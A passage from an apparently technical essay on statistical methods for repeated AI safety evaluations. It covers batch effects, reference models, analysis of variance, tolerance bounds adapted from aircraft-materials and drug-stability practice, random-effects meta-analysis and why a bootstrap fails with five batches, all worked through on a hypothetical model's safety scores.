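R* = √(σ²(responses)/σ²(problems) × cost of a new problem/cost of one response)

With the researchers' median variances, the optimal number of runs is 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. Five runs are optimal only if writing and checking a new problem costs as much as about 88 responses, but a few runs too many or too few make little difference. The researchers consider precision a minor reason to repeat runs on this benchmark. Their main reason is that estimating the variances requires at least two runs, and they recommend a pilot with two or three.

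The same reasoning applies to batches if the cost of setting up a batch replaces the cost of a problem. For version A, the ratio of within-batch to between-batch variance is 0.67/2.33, or 0.29, almost the same as Zhou and colleagues' 0.28. Four runs per batch would be best if setting up a batch cost as much as 56 runs. If it cost as much as 14, two would be better.

The 23% limit may not hold for safety tests. The study covers one set of coding problems at a temperature of 0.3, and response noise usually grows with temperature. Prompts that a model handles safely about half the time would also raise the limit. All five runs for each model and wording went to the provider as a single job, so the study did not measure variance between batches.

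Studies of other tasks also favour more questions over more repeats. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two ways for a model to search the web before answering factual questions, and tried three plans that each used about 34 million tokens.

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
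| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The plan with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the plan with five answers per search. Setting the temperature to zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but left the standard error almost unchanged, which supports Miller's advice. A reliability analysis by Žatuchin, which *GYROval* (2026) describes, also supports that advice. Going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

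Evaluators may run out of questions. Messing's plan for the MMLU exam questions used the estimated variances to allocate the budget, first to new questions until all 200 were in use, and then to new wordings. Repeats can also be the better choice when two models are compared on the same questions, because differences in difficulty partly cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that answer noise is typically the larger part of the remaining noise.

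Pilot data give a better estimate of the total error than of its parts. Ning and colleagues used a 96-question pilot to forecast the standard errors of all three of their plans to within 4%. But when they raised the number of searches from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%. Version A's split is also rough. If its batch means follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 4.5 points, so the plan that looks best now may not look best after ten batches.

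Evaluators can instead decide when to stop as the results come in. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes making a minimum number of runs and then continuing until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. The method treats the runs as independent, which is risky when they all come from one session. With a minimum of four runs and a target width of 3 points, testing in version A's third batch would stop after four runs with an interval from 95.7 to 98.3, entirely above the average of 95. Computing the interval from batch means and adding sessions instead of runs would be safer for repeated safety tests.

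### Testing every version in every batch

Developers often test a new model version when it is finished and compare its score with the old version's score from months earlier. The difference then includes both the change in the model and any change in the test. Version A scored 93 in its second batch and 97 in its third. If the 97 had been an old version's only score and the 93 a new version's, the new version would have appeared 4 points less safe, even though the model was the same. More runs in either batch would make the 4-point difference look more certain without revealing its cause.

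A crossed design solves this by running every version in every batch. If a batch lowers two versions' scores by 2 points each, the difference between them is unchanged. Alternating between versions within a batch also helps, because a change in server traffic halfway through then affects both.

Zhou and colleagues' ranking is an example of this problem. They ran different models on different days between 23 March and 6 April 2026, and they acknowledge that their data can't reveal drift over time. Any drift would affect the gaps between models in the ranking, but the intervals don't account for it.

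METR used a crossed design when it replaced its test software, running five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new software to isolate the software's effect. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, while the other three models showed no significant difference. If METR had tested o3 only with the old software and its successor only with the new, the comparison would have understated the successor's progress. The results also show that a change in the test can affect some models more than others. When it does, subtracting one model's score from another's removes only the part of the effect that both models share.

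### A reference model

Running every old version in every batch soon becomes expensive and may be impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A cheaper option is to run one unchanged reference model in every batch. An open model with weights stored on the evaluators' own servers is a good choice, because no company can update or withdraw it.

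*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tests this idea on votes by people who compare answers from two models and can mark both as bad. Of 18 unchanged models, 17 appeared to get worse, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Since the models hadn't changed, the voters' standards must have risen. For each model, the researchers then subtracted the monthly change they had measured on pairs of other unchanged models. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month, although four models still had a significant trend.

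A reference model shows that the test has changed, but not which part of it. Evaluators can check the grader separately by saving a set of responses and grading them again in each session. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a version of this check that uses responses people have already labelled. The responses and labels never change, so any change in the scores must come from the grader.

Suppose that the evaluators also ran a reference model in each of version A's five batches, with four runs each time.

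| Batch | Version A | Reference model | Version A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 91 | 5 |
| 2 | 93 | 88.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 97 | 92 | 5 |
| 4 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 5 | 94 | 88.5 | 5.5 |

The two models' scores rise and fall together, which suggests that most of the variation between batches comes from the test. Version A's lead averages 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 1.58 for its own batch means. The standard error of the lead is 0.35/√5 = 0.16. With five batches, a one-sided 95% bound lies 2.13 standard errors below the mean (the usual 1.645 is too small because the standard deviation is an estimate). The lower bound on the lead is therefore 5.0 − 2.13 × 0.16, or about 4.7 points.

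The small standard deviation is partly luck. If the reference model's runs scatter as much as version A's, run noise alone would give the lead a standard deviation of √(0.17 + 0.17), or about 0.58. Using that figure lowers the bound slightly, to about 4.6. More runs per batch help more here than they did for the score itself, because the shared batch effects cancel and most of the remaining variation is run noise.

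However, the 4.7-point lead doesn't show whether version A is safe enough. Version A could be 4.7 points better than a dangerous reference model and still be dangerous. Errors that affect both models equally also cancel out in the comparison. If the grader wrongly passes an extra 3% of responses from each model, version A's true score is 92 and the reference model's is 87, but the lead is still 5 points.

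Adding the reference model's average score of 90 back to the lead doesn't help either. The reference model's batch means have a standard deviation of 1.54, so adding its score brings back the variation between sessions. The result is 95 with a standard error of 0.71, the same as before. A developer who has to show that at least 94% of responses are safe still needs more batches, or a reference model whose true score is already known from better evidence.

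## Deciding whether batches can be pooled

Evaluators can combine version A's five batches with or without accounting for which batch each run came from. Accounting for it roughly doubles the standard error. Both methods assume that all five batches measured the same thing, and evaluators have to check most of that assumption by reading records before they calculate anything.

### Checks that need no statistics

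Two batches are comparable only if the evaluators used the same prompts, grader version and settings, such as temperature and response length limit. Makers of aircraft materials write such conditions into a specification. In *Tenax®-E TPWF PEEK-HTA40 E13 3K 5HS Material Allowables Statistical Analysis Report*, Chavez-Salas (2023) analyses strength tests of a carbon-fibre fabric for NCAMP, a Wichita State University centre that publishes materials data for aircraft companies to share. Chavez-Salas tells companies to assume that the data don't apply to material bought under a different specification.

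AI evaluators could keep a similar list of conditions and log them for each batch. They can repair some mismatches afterwards. If the grader changed between sessions, they can regrade the saved responses from every batch with one grader version. Regrading can't fix a change in temperature or agent software, because that change affected the responses themselves.

The mix of prompt categories also has to match. It doesn't match if, for example, evaluators replace some prompts between two batches and the second has more fraud requests and fewer copyright requests.

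| Category | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 98 of 100 safe (98%) | 156 of 160 safe (97.5%) |
| Copyright | 90 of 100 safe (90%) | 35 of 40 safe (87.5%) |
| All prompts | 188 of 200 safe (94%) | 191 of 200 safe (95.5%) |

The overall score rises by 1.5 points even though the model does worse in both categories. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens because the second batch has a larger share of the prompts that the model handles well. Weighting the two categories equally, as in the first batch, gives the second batch a score of 92.5, which shows the decline.

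Evaluators should score crashed and missing responses by the same rule in every batch. If a run of 200 prompts has 184 safe responses, 6 unsafe ones and 10 crashes, the score is 97 if crashes count as safe, 96.8 if they are left out, and 92 if they count as unsafe. Two batches scored by different rules could differ by 5 points for this reason alone. Leaving crashes out can also mislead if the model crashes mostly on the prompts it handles worst. For example, an agent may run out of memory only on long tasks, which also give it more chances to leak something. Evaluators should therefore report the number of crashes in each batch as well as the rule.

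### Analysis of variance

Once the batches have passed these checks, analysis of variance can show whether their means differ by more than run noise would explain. It compares the within-batch mean square with the between-batch mean square. The first is the average variance inside the batches, which is 0.667 for version A. The second is the variance of the batch means multiplied by the number of runs per batch, or 2.5 × 4 = 10. If all five batches had the same true mean, their observed means would vary only because of run noise. Averaging four runs divides the variance of that noise by four, and multiplying by four restores it, so both mean squares would estimate the variance of the run noise and their ratio would be close to 1.

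For version A the ratio is 10/0.667 = 15. How unusual this is depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information in each estimate. The five batch means have 4 (one less than their number), and the 20 runs have 15 (one less than the number of runs in each batch, summed over the five batches). With these degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a ratio above 3.06 in 5% of cases and a ratio of 15 or more in about 1 in 25,000, so run noise can't plausibly explain the differences between version A's batches.

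The two mean squares lead to the same between-batch variance as the earlier estimate:

between-batch variance = (10 − 0.667)/4 = 2.33

The intraclass correlation for batches is therefore 2.33/(2.33 + 0.67) = 0.78. With four runs per batch, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.78 = 3.33, so the 20 runs contain about as much information about the long-run mean as 20/3.33 = 6 independent runs.

Five batches are too few to estimate the intraclass correlation precisely. If the data are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.97. When batches agree more closely, the between-batch mean square can be smaller than the within-batch mean square, which makes the estimated between-batch variance negative. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, but a true variance above zero can easily produce one.

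Analysis of variance also assumes that results vary by the same amount in every batch. Levene's test, which Chavez-Salas uses for materials, checks this by comparing the batches' average distances between each result and its batch median. Every batch for version A has the same spread, so the test finds no difference.

### The Anderson–Darling test and aircraft materials

The k-sample Anderson–Darling test doesn't assume a bell curve. It tests whether all the batches could have come from the same population, so it can pick up differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. For each score in the data, it compares the share of runs at or below that score in one batch with the share in all batches together. In version A's data, 8 of the 20 runs scored 94 or lower, including all four in batch 2 and none in batch 3. The test squares such differences, gives more weight to those near the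 top and bottom of the range, and adds them up. The version that Chavez-Salas gives is

ADK = (n − 1)/(n²(k − 1)) × Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ hⱼ(nFᵢⱼ − nᵢHⱼ)²/(Hⱼ(n − Hⱼ) − nhⱼ/4)

Here n is the total number of runs, k the number of batches and nᵢ the number of runs in batch i. For the j-th distinct score, hⱼ is the number of runs with that score, and Hⱼ is the number of runs with a lower score plus half of hⱼ. Fᵢⱼ is Hⱼ computed within batch i only.

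The result averages about 1 when the batches come from the same population. For version A it is 2.97, well above the critical value of about 1.6 at the 5% level, so this test also rejects the idea that the batches are alike. (Some software leaves out the division by k − 1 and would give 11.9, with a critical value four times as large.)

Aircraft designers need to know a strength that 90% or 99% of a carbon-fibre material will exceed, with 95% confidence. This is called a basis value, and because strength varies between batches, engineers use the Anderson–Darling test to choose how to calculate it. If the batches pass, engineers may treat all the specimens as one sample; otherwise, they can use a method based on analysis of variance that allows for differences between batches. These methods come from the *Composite Materials Handbook* (CMH-17). According to *cmstatr* (Kloppenborg, 2020), a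 paper about an open-source program that implements them, industry and aviation regulators widely accept them.

The validation notes for cmstatr reproduce two of the handbook's examples. Three batches with a test result of 0.793 passed, and three others with 3.024 failed. The failing batches had mean strengths of 101.5, 110.4 and 97.1, and the weakest of their 20 specimens measured 87.3. The batch-aware method gave a 90% basis value of 63.2, while treating the same 20 specimens as one normally distributed sample gives about 87.7. Most of this gap comes from having only three batches, which are too few to rule out a much worse fourth. Chavez-Salas warns that the batch-aware method "may produce excessively conservative basis values" and sometimes adds an estimate from another method.

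Kloppenborg's program lets engineers override a failed test, but it lists the override in its output. AI evaluators who pool batches despite a failed test could likewise report that they did so and why.

### A looser threshold for drug batches

Drug companies face the same choice when they set a shelf life. They store several batches of a drug, often only three, and measure how quickly each one degrades. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug regulators in many countries, explains how to decide whether to pool the batches in *Evaluation of Stability Data* (Q1E, 2003). The company first tests whether the batches degrade at the same rate and whether they started at the same level. If either differs, the company estimates it separately for each batch, calculates a shelf life for each, and uses the shortest.

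Q1E sets the significance level for these tests at 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05 because small studies would otherwise miss too many real differences. At this level, a quarter of tests on identical batches will wrongly find a difference. The opposite error is more serious, though. Keeping identical batches apart usually shortens the shelf life the company can claim, while pooling batches that differ could leave patients with a drug that has degraded too far.

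The table shows the chance that an analysis of variance would detect differences between batches if they varied as much as version A's.

| Design | At the 0.05 level | At the 0.25 level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 batches of 2 runs | 42% | 77% |
| 3 batches of 4 runs | 76% | 90% |
| 5 batches of 4 runs | 93% | 98% |

With three batches of two runs each, the usual test would miss the differences between batches more than half the time. Testing at the 0.25 level helps most in these small designs, though it still misses them almost a quarter of the time.

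ICH has since combined Q1E and its other older stability guidelines into a single document, Q1. EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* lists Q1 as superseding Q1A to Q1F. RAPS's *ICH releases overhauled stability guideline* reports that the draft included a new part on statistical evaluation and moved guidance from Q1E into an annex on modelling. The final version came out on 26 November 2026 with several changes from the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). The statistical argument for a looser level in small studies doesn't depend on the guideline, but an evaluator who wants to cite the 0.25 level as current practice should check it against the final text of Q1.

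### Test first, or always allow for batches?

Under CMH-17 and Q1E, analysts first test whether batches differ and pool them if the test finds no difference. The alternative is to allow for between-batch variance regardless of any test result. Miller's clustered standard errors work this way for related questions. The analyst groups the questions by how they were written, without first testing whether scores within a group are correlated.

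The main objection to testing first is that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose three batches of four runs have means that scatter by only 0.41 points, which is what run noise alone would produce on average. The 95% upper bound on the true standard deviation of such batch means is still 1.8 points, more than the 1.58 observed for version A. A developer who pooled these batches would report a small standard error even though the data are compatible with large differences between sessions. Testing first also rewards small studies, because a study with fewer batches is more likely to pass.

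Batches can also agree because they weren't really separate. Chavez-Salas notes that manufacturers usually make the material for a qualification programme within two or three weeks, sometimes with ingredients from the same production batch, so the results vary less than later production will. To correct for this, engineers using the handbook can raise a standard deviation that is less than 8% of the mean to at least 6% of the mean before calculating, until they have data from about 8 to 15 production batches. Safety evaluators have no comparable figure for normal variation between sessions.

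The argument for testing first is that allowing for differences between batches makes the result less precise when there are none. The table shows the typical distance between the mean and its 95% lower confidence bound for batches of four runs, assuming version A's run noise and no true differences between batches.

| Batches | Ignoring batches | Allowing for batches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 points | 1.82 points |
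| 3 | 0.42 points | 0.69 points |
| 5 | 0.32 points | 0.39 points |
| 10 | 0.22 points | 0.24 points |

With two batches, allowing for between-batch variance makes the summary 1.3 points more conservative, which could decide whether a model clears a threshold. With five, the difference is less than 0.1 points, so there is little to gain from pooling even when pooling would be correct. Always allowing for this variance is therefore the better default for a conservative summary. Developers with only two or three batches have the most to gain from testing first whether they can pool, but their tests are also the least able to detect a difference between batches, so they would do better to run more batches.

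Analysis of variance and the Anderson–Darling test are still useful even if they don't determine the method. A ratio of 15 is a good reason to look for what changed between sessions.

### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary test assumes that the batches are the same until the data show otherwise, whereas an equivalence test assumes that they differ by an important amount until the data show that they don't. The evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference between two batches and call the batches equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so this amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

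Version A's first and third batches have means of 96 and 97. The difference of 1 point has a standard error of √(0.667/4 + 0.667/4) = 0.58 and a 90% interval from about 0 to 2.0. An ordinary test at the 5% level finds no significant difference, so an analyst who used this test to decide could pool the two batches. An equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 points fails because the true difference could be as large as 2. Four runs per batch are too few to show either that the batches differ or that they are close enough to pool.

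More runs would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. If two batches were identical, the evaluators would need about 6 runs in each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1.5 points, and about 12 for a margin of 1 point. They should set the margin before they see the scores and base it on the decision the scores will inform. If the threshold for release is 94 and the model scores about 95, a margin of 1.5 points is too wide, because a difference that size could change whether the model passes.

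NCAMP likewise requires manufacturers that want to use its shared data to show first that they can reproduce the original material properties. Chavez-Salas says that the manufacturer and the certifying agency must agree on whether the test plan is adequate.

A successful equivalence test covers only the sessions it compared. Two batches run on the same afternoon may be equivalent within half a point, but that is little evidence about batches run a month later. To make a claim about future batches, evaluators would have to show that the between-batch standard deviation is below a margin. Three batches are rarely enough for that, as the example with an upper bound of 1.8 points shows.

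### When to leave a batch out

Version A's second batch has the lowest mean, 93. Dropping it would raise the average from 95 to 95.5 and lower the standard error from 0.71 to 0.65. The model would look safer and more consistent even though it had not changed. Evaluators should therefore exclude a batch only for a documented fault, whatever its score.

A fault makes a batch a different test from the one the evaluators planned. For example, the server might have loaded the wrong model version, or a software error might have cut off the grader's instructions. Evidence of a fault should come from logs or settings, and should be strong enough to justify excluding the batch even if its score had been ordinary. A low score is a good reason to check the logs, but high-scoring batches need the same check. If evaluators look for faults only in low-scoring batches, they will exclude only those, and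 the average will rise even if every fault they find is real. One safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the scores decide which faults justify exclusion.

Outlier tests can help decide which results to examine. The maximum normed residual test, which Chavez-Salas uses, takes the result farthest from the mean and divides its distance from the mean by the standard deviation. Version A's second batch lies 2 points from the mean, or 1.26 standard deviations. The limit for five values at the 5% level is 1.72, so the test doesn't flag it. A flagged value isn't necessarily wrong. In a handbook example that cmstatr reproduces, a specimen had a value of 2.119, above the limit of 2.020, but the comparison of batches still included it. Chavez-Salas identifies every outlier in the report and explains any he removes.

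If a reference model's score drops in the same batch as the tested model's, that suggests the test changed. The shared drop doesn't justify excluding the batch without a known fault, because future batches may vary in the same way. If evaluators find a fault, they should exclude every result it affected, rerun the batch if they can, and report the summary with and without the excluded results.

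## Computing a lower bound from several batches

Version A's 20 runs average 95. The lower bound that goes with this average depends on which future results the bound has to cover.

| Calculation | What the bound applies to | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs treated as independent | Long-run mean, same prompts | 94.4 (too high) |
| Five batch means | Long-run mean, same prompts | 93.5 |
| Five batch means plus prompt variance | Long-run mean, new prompts | 92.5 |
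| Prediction bound | The next batch of four runs | 91.3 |
| Tolerance bound | 90% of future batches of four runs | 89.6 |
| Analysis-of-variance bound | 90% of future single runs | 89.5 |

Most of these bounds have the same form:

bound = mean − k × s

Here s is a standard deviation and k is a factor that depends on the question and the number of results. Engineers use the same form for the strength of aircraft materials. *Solvay Cytec Cycom 5320-1 T650 Unitape Gr 145 Qualification Statistical Analysis Report* (Clarkson, 2017) explains it for a carbon-fibre tape that NCAMP tested.

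### The long-run mean

For a lower confidence bound on the mean, k = t/√n, where n is the number of independent results. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because s is itself an estimate and may be too small by chance. For a 95% bound, t is 1.73 with 20 results and 2.13 with five, and it falls towards 1.645 as n grows.

An analyst who treats the 20 runs as independent uses their overall standard deviation of 1.62 and gets 95 − 1.73 × 1.62/√20 = 94.4. An analyst who treats each batch as one result uses the standard deviation of the five batch means, 1.58, and gets 95 − 2.13 × 1.58/√5 = 93.5. If the release threshold is 94, version A passes under the first calculation and fails under the second.

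The first calculation does not account for differences between batches. If the variances estimated from version A's data are right, its 95% lower bound would lie below the true mean in only about 80% of repetitions.

When every batch has the same number of runs, reducing the 20 scores to five batch means loses no information about the long-run mean or its error. The batch means still reflect the scatter between runs in a batch, which makes them vary a little more.

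### The next batch

A prediction bound also covers the scatter of the new batch, so it uses k = t√(1 + 1/n). For version A, k = 2.13 × √1.2 = 2.34, and the bound is 95 − 2.34 × 1.58 = 91.3.

Evaluators can also use this bound as an alarm. If the next batch scores 90, either an event with a 5% chance has happened or something has changed, so they have a reason to check the logs. Over a year of batches they should expect some false alarms, and more if the first five batches happened to agree unusually well.

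### Nearly all future batches

If evaluators knew the true mean and standard deviation of the batch scores, they could calculate the value that 90% of batches exceed as the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. They have only estimates, and both could be wrong in the dangerous direction. The tolerance factor allows for both errors at once:

k = t′/√n

where t′ is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 1.28√n. The noncentral t is the distribution of a t statistic when the true mean is some distance from the value being tested. In this case the distance is the 1.28 standard deviations between the mean and the tenth percentile. For five batches the noncentrality is 2.87, t′ is 7.62 and k is 3.407. The tolerance bound is therefore 95 − 3.407 × 1.58 = 89.6.

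Most of the gap between 95 and 89.6 comes from having so few batches. If the true mean and standard deviation equaled the estimates, 90% of batches would exceed 93.0. The other 3.4 points allow for the possibility that the five batches made the mean look too high or the standard deviation too low.

Evaluators also need to say whether the 90% refers to batch scores, single runs or the true means behind the batch scores. *One-Sided Tolerance Limits in Balanced and Unbalanced One-Way Random Models* (Krishnamoorthy and Mathew, 2004) separates limits for observed values from limits for the underlying group values. It mentions bottles of coal, where the buyer cares about the true sulphur content of each bottle and not about measurement error. Similarly, someone may want to know how safe version A is in each session, apart from run noise. The bound of 89.6 is slightly cautious here, because four-run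 averages vary a little more than the true session means.

### New prompts

The bounds so far apply only to the 200 prompts used in the test. For a new set of 200 prompts, the standard error rises from 0.71 to 1.48 because responses also vary between prompts. We estimated this variance earlier at about 340 by subtracting run noise and batch differences from the total variance of a response. Averaged over 200 prompts, it adds 1.70 to the variance of 0.50 from batches and run noise.

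The multiplier is now about 1.67 instead of 2.13 because most of the variance comes from the prompts, and 200 prompts give a much better estimate of the spread between prompts than five batches give of the spread between batches. The bound is 95 − 1.67 × 1.48 = 92.5.

This approximation assumes that a bad session affects all prompts equally and that the 200 prompts are independent draws from the kind of prompt the reader cares about. Evaluators who have kept the individual verdicts can check the figure of 340 by calculating each prompt's safe rate over the 20 runs and seeing how much the rates vary.

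The bound depends more on whether the prompts are independent than on the exact variance. Suppose the list contains only 40 different requests, each in five near-identical wordings that the model handles alike. The prompt part of the variance would then be 340/40 = 8.5 instead of 1.70, and the bound would fall to about 90.

If a regulator runs one batch of four runs with its own 200 prompts, the variance of the difference between its score and the developer's average is 2 × 1.70 for the two prompt sets, plus 2.5 for the new batch and 0.50 for the error in the developer's average, for a total of 6.4. The prediction bound is then about 90.6, compared with 91.3 if the regulator reuses the developer's prompts.

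### A-basis and B-basis values

The basis values that aircraft engineers calculate are lower tolerance bounds with 95% confidence. At least 90% of specimens should exceed a B-basis value, and at least 99% should exceed an A-basis value. According to Abumeri, Abdi and colleagues in *Cost Effective Computational Approach for Generation of Polymeric Composite Material Allowables*, engineers use A-basis values for a single part whose failure would make the structure lose its integrity, and B-basis values where other parts would safely take over the load.

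The same reasoning could guide the choice of percentage for a safety test. If a model's refusals are the only safeguard against giving users dangerous instructions, the 99% standard is the closer match. If filters also check the output, 90% may be enough, provided that the model and the filters don't tend to fail on the same requests.

The *Composite Materials Handbook* also sets minimum amounts of data. A B-basis value needs at least 3 batches and 18 specimens, and an A-basis value needs at least 5 batches and 55 specimens, according to *Assessing the Robustness of Uncertainty Determination for In-Plane Property Datasets* (Edser, 2026). The fuller sampling plans require 10 batches for either type of value. Version A's 5 batches and 20 runs would meet the lower requirement for a B-basis value but not for an A-basis value.

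The analysis-of-variance method, which engineers use when batches differ too much to pool, gives a bound for single specimens, which correspond to single runs. It starts with the standard deviation of a single run, including the differences between batches. With R runs per batch,

S² = between-batch mean square/R + (R − 1)/R × within-batch mean square

For version A this is 10/4 + 3/4 × 0.667 = 3.0, so S is 1.73. Adding the between-batch variance of 2.33 to the within-batch variance of 0.67 also gives 3.0.

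Next comes the factor. If the batches didn't differ at all, the 20 runs would be 20 independent results, and the right factor would be k₀ = 1.926. If all runs in a batch were identical, there would be only five independent results, and the right factor would be k₁ = 3.407. The method interpolates between the two:

T = (k₀ − k₁/√R + (k₁ − k₀)w)/(1 − 1/√R)

w = √(u/(u + R − 1))

The ratio of the two mean squares, u, is 15 for version A, so w = √(15/18) = 0.913 and T = 3.149. This T is about 83% of the way from the factor for 20 results to the factor for five. The bound is 95 − 3.149 × 1.73 = 89.5.

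Clarkson gives this formula, and the source code of Kloppenborg's cmstatr program, *Calculate k factor for basis values (kB, kA) with normal distribution*, implements it. The code uses k₀ when the ratio of mean squares is 1 or less, because the data then show no sign of batch effects.

Krishnamoorthy and Mathew derived a different approximation that can serve as a check. It keeps the n − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom of the batch means and raises the noncentrality from 2.87 to 2.91 to account for run noise. For version A it also gives 89.5. In their simulations of designs with 3 to 35 batches, this approximation came close to the intended 95% confidence when at least half of the variance lay between batches, as it does for version A. It did badly when batches didn't differ; with 35 such batches of 25 results, the actual confidence was only 65%.

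For such cases, Krishnamoorthy and Mathew recommend a simulation. It draws thousands of sets of values for the true mean and variances that could plausibly have produced the data, and calculates the 10th percentile of the results for each set. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of these 10th percentiles. In their tests, the confidence was at least 94% in nearly every design, and as high as 99% with only three batches.

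The bound for single runs, 89.5, is almost the same as the bound for four-run batches, 89.6, because most of the variation in version A's scores lies between batches.

The A-basis calculation is the same but uses larger factors, 3.295 for 20 results and 5.741 for five. It gives 85.8 for version A. A developer who reported this value would be claiming, based on 20 runs that all scored at least 92, that at least 99% of future runs will score above 85.8. The value is this low mainly because five batches provide little information about rare bad sessions, rather than because of the model itself. Clarkson labels the method's results "estimates" when there are fewer than five batches.

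### Batches of unequal size

The calculations from batch means assume that each batch has the same number of runs. Suppose instead that version A's third batch, with a mean of 97, had 40 runs, while the others still had four. The average over all 56 runs would be 96.3 because the best batch supplied most of the data, even though 40 runs in one batch provide very little information about other batches.

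Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials of different sizes. They use random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the true result of each trial as a draw from a wider population. Applied to batches, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the between-batch variance from how far the batch means scatter beyond what run noise explains.
2. Give each batch a weight of 1/(between-batch variance + within-batch variance/runs in the batch).
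3. Take the weighted average of the batch means.
4. Calculate its standard error and a lower bound.

In the example with 40 runs, the estimated between-batch variance is 3.38. The third batch has ten times as many runs as each of the others, but its weight is only about 4% higher (0.295 compared with 0.282). These weights give an average of 95.0.

The older and more common method for the fourth step is DerSimonian–Laird. It uses a standard error of 1/√(sum of the weights) and a multiplier from the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. This treats the estimated between-batch variance as exact, but with five batches the estimate can easily be half or double the true value.

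The Hartung–Knapp method keeps the same weighted average but calculates the standard error from how far the batch means actually lie from it:

standard error² = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/((n − 1)Σwᵢ)

where yᵢ is the mean of batch i, wᵢ its weight, ȳ the weighted average and n the number of batches. It also takes the multiplier from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.13 for five batches. When all batches have the same size, the result is exactly the bound from the batch means.

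The standard error from this formula can be smaller than the DerSimonian–Laird one when the batch means happen to lie close together. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) examines a correction that uses the larger of the two standard errors. The table shows the results of all three methods for version A.

| Method | Five batches of 4 runs | Four batches of 4 runs and one of 40 |
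|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian–Laird | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Hartung–Knapp | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Modified Hartung–Knapp | 93.5 | 93.2 |

The DerSimonian–Laird bound of 93.8 has less than the nominal 95% confidence, even though the differences look small. With five equal batches and little run noise, a bound 1.645 standard errors below the mean would hold in about 91% of repetitions, and with three batches in about 88%.

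IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, measured the problem by simulating 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many combinations of trial size and variation between trials. The simulated treatment had no average effect, so a test at the 5% level should have found a significant effect 5% of the time. The table shows how often each method found one with five trials whose true results differed.

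| Sizes of the five trials | DerSimonian–Laird | Hartung–Knapp |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.7–12.7% | 4.7–5.5% |
| One small, four large | 8.2–13.6% | 5.5–6.7% |
| Mix of small and large | 9.9–14.7% | 5.6–7.9% |
| One large, four small | 11.6–14.5% | 5.3–9.9% |

The choice of method matters in practice. IntHout and colleagues reanalysed 689 published meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database, a collection of medical reviews. With DerSimonian–Laird, 315 of them showed a significant effect, and a quarter of those effects were no longer significant with Hartung–Knapp.

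Hartung–Knapp is therefore the better default for safety tests, but the last row of the table shows that it can have up to twice the intended error rate when one batch is much larger than the rest. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* (Duan, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) also found that it works well for a few trials of equal size and less well for unequal ones. The modified version came closer to 95% coverage, and two newer methods based on simulation came closer still. Unlike medical researchers, who must work with existing trials, safety evaluators can address this problem by giving every batch the same number of runs.

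The analysis-of-variance method for tolerance bounds can also handle unequal batches. Clarkson replaces R with an effective batch size, which is 6.6 in the example with 40 runs, well below the average of 11.2 runs per batch. But the method still subtracts T × S from the plain average of all specimens, so in the example, where that average is 96.3, the one large, high-scoring batch would raise the bound.

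### Why a bootstrap doesn't help with five batches

The bootstrap is a popular way to get a bound without formulas. The analyst draws a sample at random from the data, with replacement, calculates its mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The 5th percentile of these means is the lower bound. For batched data the analyst should draw whole batches, because drawing single runs would ignore the batch effects and give a bound of about 94.4 again.

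Five batches have only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible ordered samples, so random draws are unnecessary. For version A, 126 of these samples (4.0%) have a mean below 94, and 247 (7.9%) have a mean of 94 or less. The 5th percentile is therefore 94.0, half a point higher than the bound of 93.5 from the t distribution.

The bootstrap bound is too high for two reasons. First, the variance of resampled batches around the sample's mean is the sum of squares divided by five instead of four, so their means have a standard deviation of 0.63 instead of the usual standard error of 0.71. Second, the bootstrap doesn't allow for the chance that these five batches happened to be more alike than batches usually are, which the t distribution covers with its larger multiplier. If batch scores follow a bell curve, a bound only 1 point below the mean has a confidence level of about 88%, using the usual standard error.

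An analyst could correct both problems by widening the bootstrap distribution and using a larger multiplier, but that would amount to using the t formula. The bootstrap is even less useful for prediction and tolerance bounds. It can only reproduce batches that have already occurred, so it can never give a bound below 93, version A's worst batch. With dozens of batches these objections mostly disappear, and the bootstrap becomes a reasonable choice when scores clearly don't follow a bell curve.

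### How much depends on the bell curve

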